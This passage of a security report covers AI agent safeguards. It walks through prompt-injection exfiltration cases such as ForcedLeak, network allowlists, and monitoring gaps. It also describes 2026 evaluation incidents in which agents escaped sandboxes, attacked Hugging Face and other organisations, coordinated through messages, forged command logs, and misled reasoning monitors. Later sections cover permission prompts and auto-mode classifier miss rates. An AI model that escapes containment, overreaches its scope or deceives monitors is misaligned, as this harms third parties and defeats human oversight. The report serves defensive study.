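This also stops employees from switching to a personal account to escape the company's settings, at least on the company network. But McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide to limiting the damage agents can do, that decrypting traffic is expensive and can break other software in ways that are hard to diagnose.

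Administrators who write their own allowlist for Cowork may still be able to filter only by hostname. According to Anthropic's reference, one setting for company-managed installations controls which hosts the agent's tools can reach "by name". Each host on such a list needs the same examination as the file-sharing service. Rehberger warned that other domains on the chat product's default list, which includes GitHub, might allow similar leaks.

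It is also unclear how much traffic the list controls. Anthropic's overview says the organisation's network settings govern the agent's activity on the host, including web fetches. Harmonic Security says the settings do not apply to web fetches, web searches or connected tool servers. If Harmonic Security is right, an agent with an empty allowlist can still send requests to external servers. An administrator can check by asking Cowork to fetch a harmless page from a domain that is not on the list.

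For the most sensitive services, McKerchar recommends a stricter design in which the agent cannot write network requests. It chooses a tool from a fixed menu and fills in the parameters, and a separate process holds the credential and makes the call. For the file-sharing service, the menu might contain one tool that downloads a named price list. The agent could not post a comment, even if instructed to. It also could not try a new service or function until someone had written a tool for it. McKerchar found no single project that supplied the whole design, and he suggests starting with three to five sensitive services, such as payments.

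### ForcedLeak and the lapsed domain

An attacker can also gain control of an approved domain. In 2025 the security company Noma found such a case in Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for agents that work with customer records, and named it ForcedLeak.

Many companies use Salesforce to put a contact form on their website that anyone can fill in as a potential customer. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes how an attacker could hide instructions in a form entry. When an employee later asked Salesforce's AI agent to process the entry, the agent would collect email addresses from the customer database and add them to the web address of a request to an outside server. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the data left in a request for an image.

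Salesforce had a list of trusted domains but had let the registration of one of them expire. An attacker could have registered that domain and received the data. Noma demonstrated the attack, and these reports mention no actual theft.

The problem here was that Salesforce no longer controlled the destination, and Cowork's fix would not have helped. An image request does not need to carry an account credential and normally uses GET, so a rule that checks the account and method could have let it through.

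Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce took back the domain, and on September 8 it began blocking agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. That is a sensible repair, but it works only while someone checks that every domain on the list belongs to the expected owner.

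### What the company's own monitoring could not see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their computers to detect signs of an attack, such as a program reading stored passwords or connecting to an unfamiliar server. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why their EDR could not monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that isolated the agent also shut out the EDR, to which the whole machine appeared as one opaque process.

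In May 2026 Anthropic's remedy was a log export that administrators could retrieve afterwards, which its engineers accepted was "not the same as live monitoring". By November, Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* described a real-time stream of events that a company can feed into its own alerting systems. Cowork sends nothing until an administrator sets up a destination, and current versions omit prompt text and tool inputs by default. With those settings, PromptArmor's attack would have appeared as a command that ran successfully. An administrator who turned on those details could write an alert for uploads, but it would probably arrive after the file had been sent.

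Other records also had gaps. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* said that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, a feed that companies use to collect records of employees' sessions. Harmonic Security reports that the feed has covered Cowork since August 26, but that the audit log export still contains no Cowork events. A compliance officer who checks only that export could conclude that nobody uses the agent.

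Anthropic is also testing a setting that installs a company's own EDR sensor for Cowork. The setting is off unless an administrator configures it, and it does not solve the problem for cloud sessions, which run on computers the company does not own. McKerchar recommends cloud execution because it separates the agent more strongly from the user's machine. He also says EDR is weakest where a company does not own the host, so a company may have to choose between better isolation and better visibility.

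Better visibility might not have exposed the Cowork upload. As McKerchar puts it, "EDR sees execution, not intent." A file going from an Anthropic product to an Anthropic server would look normal to most monitoring software unless it was configured to check which account received the file.

### Lockdown Mode and the cost of closing the network

OpenAI offers a stricter network limit, called Lockdown Mode, for people who handle sensitive data. It introduced the mode for organisations using ChatGPT in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. If an injection tells ChatGPT to put a secret into a web address, the secret does not reach an outside server. This protection does not depend on judging whether each website is trustworthy.

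Users lose several features in exchange for this protection. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting turns off agent mode and deep research, ChatGPT's tool for long investigations. It also prevents ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and search results may be out of date or missing. OpenAI recommends the mode for users such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users do not need it.

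The mode does not stop injections from reaching the model, so a hostile document can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode will prevent every data leak. Users of personal accounts can switch it off for a single chat, so an attacker might first persuade someone to do that. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, so a company that uses both products has to restrict the coding agent separately.

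In company accounts, where administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, connected apps are the main remaining route for data to leave. OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker will not see the result. Reading from a trusted app is less dangerous, but it can still supply the data an attacker wants.

The customer-support agent would struggle to meet that standard because the person who receives its reply may be the attacker. The company can block every other address, but the agent still needs to reply.

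## Three kinds of network boundary: the evaluation incidents of 2026

Between July 21 and August 4, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents under test had acted on real systems outside the test. The network boundary was different in each case. OpenAI had closed its network except for one internal service, and the agents got out through it. Anthropic believed that the network in a contractor's tests was closed, but a mistake in the set-up had left it open. AISI had opened its network on purpose.

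All three organisations were running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To see a model's full ability, testers switch off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests. OpenAI's agents also ran without the instructions and automatic review that its products use. The network boundary was therefore almost the only safeguard left.

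### One service inside a closed network

OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation gives each agent a program with a specified flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but OpenAI let them install software through Artifactory, an internal service that fetched packages from outside. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 workers in its production dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

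| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team saw some of the activity |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of Artifactory | Received an alert, investigated and let the run continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again | Did not notice |
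| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 19–21 | Gained further access to OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert, made the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

The alert on June 27 came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic made Artifactory fail, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken control of it.

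OpenAI then withdrew a credential that many research workloads shared, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the requests that agents could send to Artifactory. It restarted the tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day. On July 16 Hugging Face announced an intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the following day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. It did not connect the intrusion with its agents until July 20.

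When one agent tried to reach the internet directly on July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then went through Artifactory, an internal service that had the outside connection the sandbox lacked. Files left Claude Cowork in a similar way, through an approved address. An internal service that can make outside requests is part of the boundary, even though it can look safer than an outside website.

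Many of the agents had a task they could not complete. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to probe the sandbox the longer they were allowed to work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber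 classifiers off.

The two accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to disqualify answers obtained by cheating, a check OpenAI had never built. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of finding each other, so they could have passed by submitting those answers without accessing Hugging Face.

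### A network that everyone believed was closed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, all in tests built by a contractor, Irregular. Claude had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target and was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, and in the most damaging case it reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data.

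Anthropic's first search missed some records, which it found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reported in September that this search had found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

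Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a usable failure rate, because most of those runs probably had no open connection to misuse. The delay in detection is more informative, as the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the intrusions either. Nobody had a reason to look for a control fault like this one until another company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

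Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. Claude had called the systems it met simulated, as its instructions implied they were. In September the company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own account of them. Its researchers had restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence in front of them:

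- Claude Mythos 5 carried on in much the same way when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this.
- An internal research model had stopped on its own once it realised that its target was real. In most of the restarted runs, it kept going.

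Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. A sealed network would have kept either fault from causing harm here. The internal model's good behaviour in July now looks partly like luck, which weakens Anthropic's earlier suggestion that newer models were handling such situations better.

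### An open network with no limits on its use

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

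Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These counts can't support a comparison between the models, because the actions were not independent. Most came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind.

On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour, a much faster response than OpenAI's. But the activity had begun on July 25, and AISI had no monitoring designed to track the evaluation as it ran.

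AISI had not told the agents to leave outside people and systems alone. It had previously been unclear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents in other runs had everything they needed and still went beyond the task. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

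### Breaking out and overstepping

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the testers intended | One internal service | None | Open internet |
| Access the agents had or gained | Internet, through flaws in that service | Open internet | Open internet |
| Did agents defeat the testers' boundary? | Yes | No | No |
| What a sound, correctly configured sandbox would have prevented | The attack on Hugging Face | All four incidents | None of the 19 actions |

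Only OpenAI's agents breached their own testers' containment. AISI's case is scope overreach, because AISI had granted the access that its agents misused. It had isolated them in virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's other systems. Anthropic's incidents fall between the two. The agents used an open connection that nobody had meant to provide, so they did not breach the testers' containment, but they then breached other organisations' security.

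A sandbox can allow or block connections to a code-hosting site, but if it allows them, an agent can use the same connection to download a tool or to send someone there a deceptive message. Stronger isolation of AISI's virtual machines would have made no difference, because the agents got out through network access that was intentionally permitted.

Narrower network rules would have helped. AISI could have allowed downloads and blocked posts, as in the file-sharing example. But if the agent's task includes posting bug reports, such a rule can't block dishonest reports while allowing honest ones.

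OpenAI's incident also began with overreach. Agents used their access for installing packages to leave each other messages on Artifactory, which didn't require exploiting a flaw. METR describes these messages as critical to the later attack, since agents used them to share credentials and divide up the work. Fixing every security flaw in Artifactory would have kept the agents off the internet, but they could still have used it to cooperate on cheating.

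A check has to compare an agent's action with its assignment to catch overreach. OpenAI's instructions limited each agent to the specified flaw, and METR found that agents often recognised they were going outside the task. One reasoned that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". If the agent could recognise this, a second model with the same instructions probably could too. Anthropic's prompts did not state which systems were in scope, so a reviewer would have had to guess, as Opus 4.7 did.

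The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the pattern across the industry is poorly controlled testing rather than models escaping. This fits the Anthropic and AISI cases well but OpenAI's less well, because OpenAI's sandbox was closed by design and agents found previously unknown flaws in order to leave it.

### Would the usual safeguards have stopped the agents?

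Both developers later tested whether the safeguards in their products would have made a difference. OpenAI created an evaluation of how often a model compromises systems outside its task, and ran its automatic review on records of the incident. Anthropic tested several of its monitors and classifiers on its first three incidents.

| Safeguard | How it works | The developer's finding |
|---|---|---|
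| OpenAI's production instructions and harness | Steer the model as it works | Compromising behaviour fell more than a hundredfold |
| OpenAI's automatic review | Checks certain tool calls before they run | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| OpenAI's reasoning monitor | Reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff | Would have raised an alarm over a day before the break-in at Hugging Face |
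| Anthropic's cyber classifiers | Block hacking requests | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Anthropic's automatic review | Checks tool calls before they run | Would have blocked two of the three |
| Anthropic's new live monitor | Blocks attempts to probe or leave the test environment | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Anthropic's new offline monitors | Read the model's reasoning afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

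The largest number in the table, the hundredfold drop, is hard to interpret. In one part of its report, OpenAI attributes the drop to ChatGPT's instructions and harness, the software around a model that runs its loop and connects it to tools. In another part, it attributes a drop of the same size to the instructions and harness of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI may have tested both, or one of the names may be a mistake. It also does not name the model it tested. By July 25 it had stopped running the research model behind most of the attack, so the result may come from a different model.

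OpenAI also gives the drop as a ratio, without the rates before and after. If it had applied equally to the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, about 12 would have remained, and they might never have found each other among tens of thousands of agents. However, a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's systems.

Instructions also differ from a check on each action because they make a model less likely to try something dangerous but cannot stop it when it does. The hundredfold drop is therefore evidence for steering the model, and OpenAI's case for runtime checks depends on the automatic review and the reasoning monitor.

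The review result is encouraging, but OpenAI does not report how many runs it tested, how many dangerous actions the reviewer would have missed, or how many harmless ones it would have stopped. Misses matter especially here because the agents shared their discoveries, so one missed action could have helped hundreds of other agents. But an attack with many steps also gives a reviewer many chances to interrupt it. Anthropic's two out of three is a small sample, but it also suggests that automatic review would have prevented much of the harm, though not all of it.

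Agents gained administrator access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters less than 13 hours after they began running commands on one of the company's workers, so a day's warning could have been enough to stop them. OpenAI had two weeks' warning in June, but a person looked at the activity and allowed it to continue. An earlier alarm would have helped only if the person who received it had decided differently.

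A model's reasoning can also mislead the monitors that read it. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model repeatedly claimed that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic's offline monitors treated this as true and concluded that nobody was being harmed. OpenAI's agents often wrote openly that they were outside their task, which made their behaviour easier for its monitor to detect. The monitor's success in that incident is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a model that has wrongly concluded its actions are harmless.

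The classifier results provide the least evidence about scope. OpenAI reports that its cyber classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, but the assigned task was itself hacking, so they would have blocked the whole test. That would have protected Hugging Face, but it doesn't show whether the classifiers can tell permitted security work from an attack on a third party. A company using an agent to test its own systems would need them to make that distinction.

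The companies whose models were involved ran all of these tests themselves, after the incidents. OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary. Both companies had already studied the incidents and had built or revised some of the monitors in response, which tends to make the results look better. No independent party has checked OpenAI's findings. METR and OpenAI had agreed to leave the effectiveness of safeguards out of METR's investigation, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR did say that the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents as well, initially for eight weeks.

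METR also found that the agents had developed a way to make the record show one command while a different one ran, which affects any check on an agent's commands. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contained such false entries, all of them small trials that were easy to spot. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two statements may refer to different logs or different runs.

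The transcripts showed agents preparing this trick, so a reviewer that saw every call might have stopped it in time. But agents had to break out of their containers to carry out the most advanced version, because it involved interfering with the machinery that runs approved commands. Without a sound sandbox, an agent could therefore get approval for one command and run another.

### Repairs to both layers

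OpenAI cut its research sandboxes off from Artifactory on July 20 and later removed the service from that environment. Its new design bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service. Two separate sets of network controls enforce this, one at the sandbox and one across the wider computing cluster, so an agent would have to defeat both. OpenAI is also using its own models to look for gaps.

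Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to block the internet by default, confirm the block before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin. The only permitted connection is to the model's API, and the keys are kept outside the test environment. Files left Cowork through that same exception, so testers need to check whose account receives the data. AISI will require a reason each time it grants internet access, and it is adding detailed network controls to its simulated targets.

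All three organisations are strengthening live monitoring. Anthropic's new classifier blocks an escape attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI is extending its reasoning monitor and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

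That last rule is probably the most useful fix to come out of the June 27 incident, because it makes pausing the default response to uncertainty. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alarm.

The testers also changed the tasks. Anthropic and AISI now check that an agent can solve each challenge by the intended route. Anthropic wants every prompt to list the permitted targets and actions, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the network is open by mistake, but a claim would then be false and may lead the agent to doubt that anything it finds is real. The evidence that instructions will be enough is mixed. Opus 4.7 responded to clues about authorisation, but OpenAI's agents knew the rules and broke them.

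In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30 percent of the time, but only after writing that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the results may not predict what they would do on a real network.

### Smaller cases from October

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes less severe behaviour from tests and from its staff's use of Claude. It groups the cases into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching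 tool.

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that the cases included a false tip to police and visa forms filed during tests. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says it notified each agency and that the effects were minimal. Stan also reports that the White House now requires disclosure.

Submitting the sensitive form was plain overreach, since anyone with web access can submit one. The link-shortening cases are closer to a containment breach, though a very mild one, because Claude got around a limit on its own tool. That limit checked the address but not where it led. None of the four kinds of incident required a new flaw or many cooperating agents.

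### What carries over to deployed agents

The frequency of such conduct in the summer incidents does not apply to ordinary product use. The agents in those incidents were told to hack something and lacked the safeguards that products include. Many had an impossible task, and OpenAI let some of them work for far longer than its products allow. OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents at once, so even rare behaviour was likely to appear somewhere. Anthropic considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

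But an earlier episode at OpenAI involved ordinary office work. On May 8, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files stored online. It had no internet access, so it tried to reach the files through Artifactory and failed. The model was still in training and did not have a product's instructions, but the problem began with files it could not open, which deployed agents encounter every day. An agent that can report a task as impossible has less reason to look for a way around the network restriction.

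The boundary failures apply more directly to deployed agents, because they did not depend on the agents' tasks. A company that connects an agent to an internal package service, a build system or a shared cache may have given it an indirect route to the internet, even if the firewall blocks direct access. If a contractor sets up the agent's environment, the company may wrongly believe that the environment is sealed. The company can check by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run, which would have revealed the fault in Irregular's tests.

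AISI's experience is the most relevant one for agents that need open access to do their jobs, such as research assistants that browse the web and support agents that write to customers. Production safeguards make misuse of that access less likely, but the sandbox can't prevent it. At AISI, a volunteer or employee on another project stopped the malicious code by reading and rejecting it.

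## Asking before acting: permission prompts and automatic review in Claude Code

The malicious code at AISI went no further because a person read it and rejected it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally relied on the same kind of human check for nearly everything it did. It works on a developer's own computer, with the developer's files, command line and network connection, so a bad command can do serious damage. Anthropic later put a sandbox around the agent's commands so that fewer of them needed approval, and then had a second model make most of the remaining decisions.

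### A prompt for each action

Action confirmation means pausing a tool call until a person approves it. Claude Code launched with a simple version, in which the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Most users were developers, and Anthropic expected them to recognise a dangerous command.

Within weeks, users showed signs of approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to each permission prompt as they see more of them. They were approving about 93 percent of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic.

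A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too. Let d be the share of prompts that are dangerous, f the fraction of harmless prompts that the user refuses, and m the fraction of dangerous prompts that the user approves. Then:

approval rate = (1 − d)(1 − f) + d × m

Suppose one permission prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, and the user refuses 7 percent of the harmless ones because they look pointless or badly timed. A user who catches every dangerous command would approve 92.9 percent of all prompts, compared with 93.0 percent for a user who catches none.

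Telling these two users apart requires knowing which prompts were dangerous. A researcher can plant dangerous commands and count the refusals, or trace real damage back to the approvals that allowed it. Data on how long people look at each prompt, and whether they refuse fewer as a session goes on, would also help.

Anthropic planted dangerous commands in the sessions of paid testers, who did not know what the study was measuring. The testers refused these commands 13.6 percent of the time overall. The rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when the tester had already seen 50 or more prompts.

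That drop looks like fatigue, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. But fatigue can't explain all the misses, because even fresh testers missed about five in six. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so developers at work probably do better, though the study can't show by how much.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission prompts. Many of the plan rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they do show that users read the plans.

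Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance. Some of these rules covered every command that starts with "python", which effectively allows anything, because a Python script can run any other command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

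Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They may be sensibly switching from reviewing each action to watching the agent's overall direction. A developer who does this can stop an agent that is slowly going wrong, but not one that deletes a database in a single step. Anthropic's engineers expect this kind of supervision to get harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

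### A sandbox that makes most prompts unnecessary

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a way to ask less often. Claude Code could now run shell commands in a sandbox that the operating system enforces, using Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. The decision path became:

1. A command that reads files, or writes only inside the project folder, runs without a prompt.
2. If the command tries to write elsewhere or use the network, the sandbox blocks it.
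3. The user can approve an exception, and the command then runs outside the sandbox.

Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent, so someone who used to see 50 would see eight. Those eight are more likely to matter because each involves an action that crosses the sandbox boundary. The figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools, its connections to local tool servers and its hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) all operate directly on the user's computer. A developer can isolate these too by running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

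### Settings that took effect before the user agreed to them

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, security researchers reported three ways to run code before the developer had answered.

In the most direct case, an attacker could add a settings file that defined a hook to a code repository. A developer would then download the repository to review a proposed change and start Claude Code there. The program read the project's settings and ran the hook before asking whether to trust the project, so even a careful developer had no chance to refuse.

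Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts a folder before it reads or runs anything in that folder's settings. Anthropic's engineers now recommend treating a newly opened project like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the developer's disk.

### How auto mode decides

In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. A tool call takes this path:

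1. The user's own permission rules apply first, except for very broad ones such as "allow anything in Python". Auto mode sets those aside because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.
2. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder.
3. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
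4. If the quick pass flags the action, the classifier considers it again, this time reasoning through the case, and makes the final decision.
5. A blocked action goes back to Claude with the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to take over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because most prompt injections arrive in them. A separate probe scans those results and adds a warning for Claude if they look like an attack. Anthropic also tested a classifier that received only the tool calls. It missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

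The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, including mass deletion, switching off logs and bypassing review on shared systems. By default, it treats only the code repository in use as trusted. In one internal case, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked this.

Claude can also delegate work to other agents, called subagents. The classifier checks each task when Claude delegates it, because inside the subagent Claude's instruction takes the place of the user's, so everything in that instruction looks authorised.

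One risky exception to auto mode's rules lets Claude install packages that the project already lists. Willison objected at launch that this would let in a listed package that an attacker had poisoned. An attack of this kind on the LiteLLM package had come to light that morning. Willison trusts a sandbox with fixed rules more than any AI reviewer.

### What the error rates measure

What auto mode's miss rate of 17 percent and false-positive rate of 0.4 percent mean for a user depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 10 are overeager, Anthropic's term for scope overreach:

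| | Quick pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions blocked | About 9 | About 8 |
| Overeager actions missed | About 1 | About 2 |
| Harmless actions blocked | About 850 | About 40 |

With both passes, about five in six blocks are false alarms. This is tolerable because Claude usually has to retry only once after a false alarm. The slower pass lets through about one more overeager action but prevents roughly 800 false alarms.

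This calculation combines rates from two test sets, one of ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff and one of 52 overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent, or between one and three of the ten. The 52 also exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and Claude overwrites the code's shared history. The user asked for a clean-up but didn't authorise overwriting the history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

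An outside test suggests that when requests are vague, auto mode can miss a much larger share of dangerous actions than 17 percent. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the testers wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service. They varied how specific each request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones.

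| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach from Anthropic staff sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to steal data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Outside test with vague requests | 142 | 81% |

The outside test's counts imply that 51 of the 142 dangerous actions never reached the classifier because an earlier step had already allowed them, so a better classifier would not have caught them. The classifier missed about 70 percent of the 91 that did reach it. Another Claude model labelled most of the actions as dangerous or harmless, with some human checking, and reasonable people could disagree about many of the labels. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat 17 percent as a general miss rate.

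A command can also do more than the user knows. In one case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks Claude to deploy a project by running a compiled tool, which also overwrites the project's source code. In another, a database update also drops three tables. Auto mode allowed both because the user had requested exactly those commands.

A proposed alternative tries the command in a sandbox first and gives the approver a short report of its effects. The report on the database showed it shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify blocking the command. The trial run adds about half a second to an allowed command. This method suits local files well, but it can't safely show the effects of emailing a customer or changing a live service.

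Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier in response to attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote against it. The main change was to give the classifier more information about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

The classifier still does well compared with the people it replaces. In the tester study, it blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that it allowed, so having them review everything as well would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

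Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, but it is weaker. Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### The employee who ran the attacker's prompt

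In the February 2026 phishing exercise, Claude gave away an employee's cloud keys in 24 of 25 runs. The prompt, which arrived by email with a friendly request to run it, instructed Claude to read the file that stores the keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address.

Checks based on the user's intent had nothing to detect, because the employee had given the agent the attacker's instructions as their own. Anthropic's engineers add that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

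A network block would have worked, and so would a rule keeping the agent out of the folder with the keys. Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access by default but lets the agent read files, so someone has to add the folder rule. The network block also has to be one the user can't waive, because an employee who has just agreed to run a colleague's script would probably approve a network request from it too.

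In auto mode, the classifier is now meant never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks for them. That should help in a case like this, but the classifier still has to recognise that an encoded upload contains secrets, and a deceived user can switch to another mode.

After the exercise, the researchers shared the working prompt on Anthropic's Slack. A colleague pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack, so the researchers added a marker to the discussion that would let them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

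### Automatic review at OpenAI

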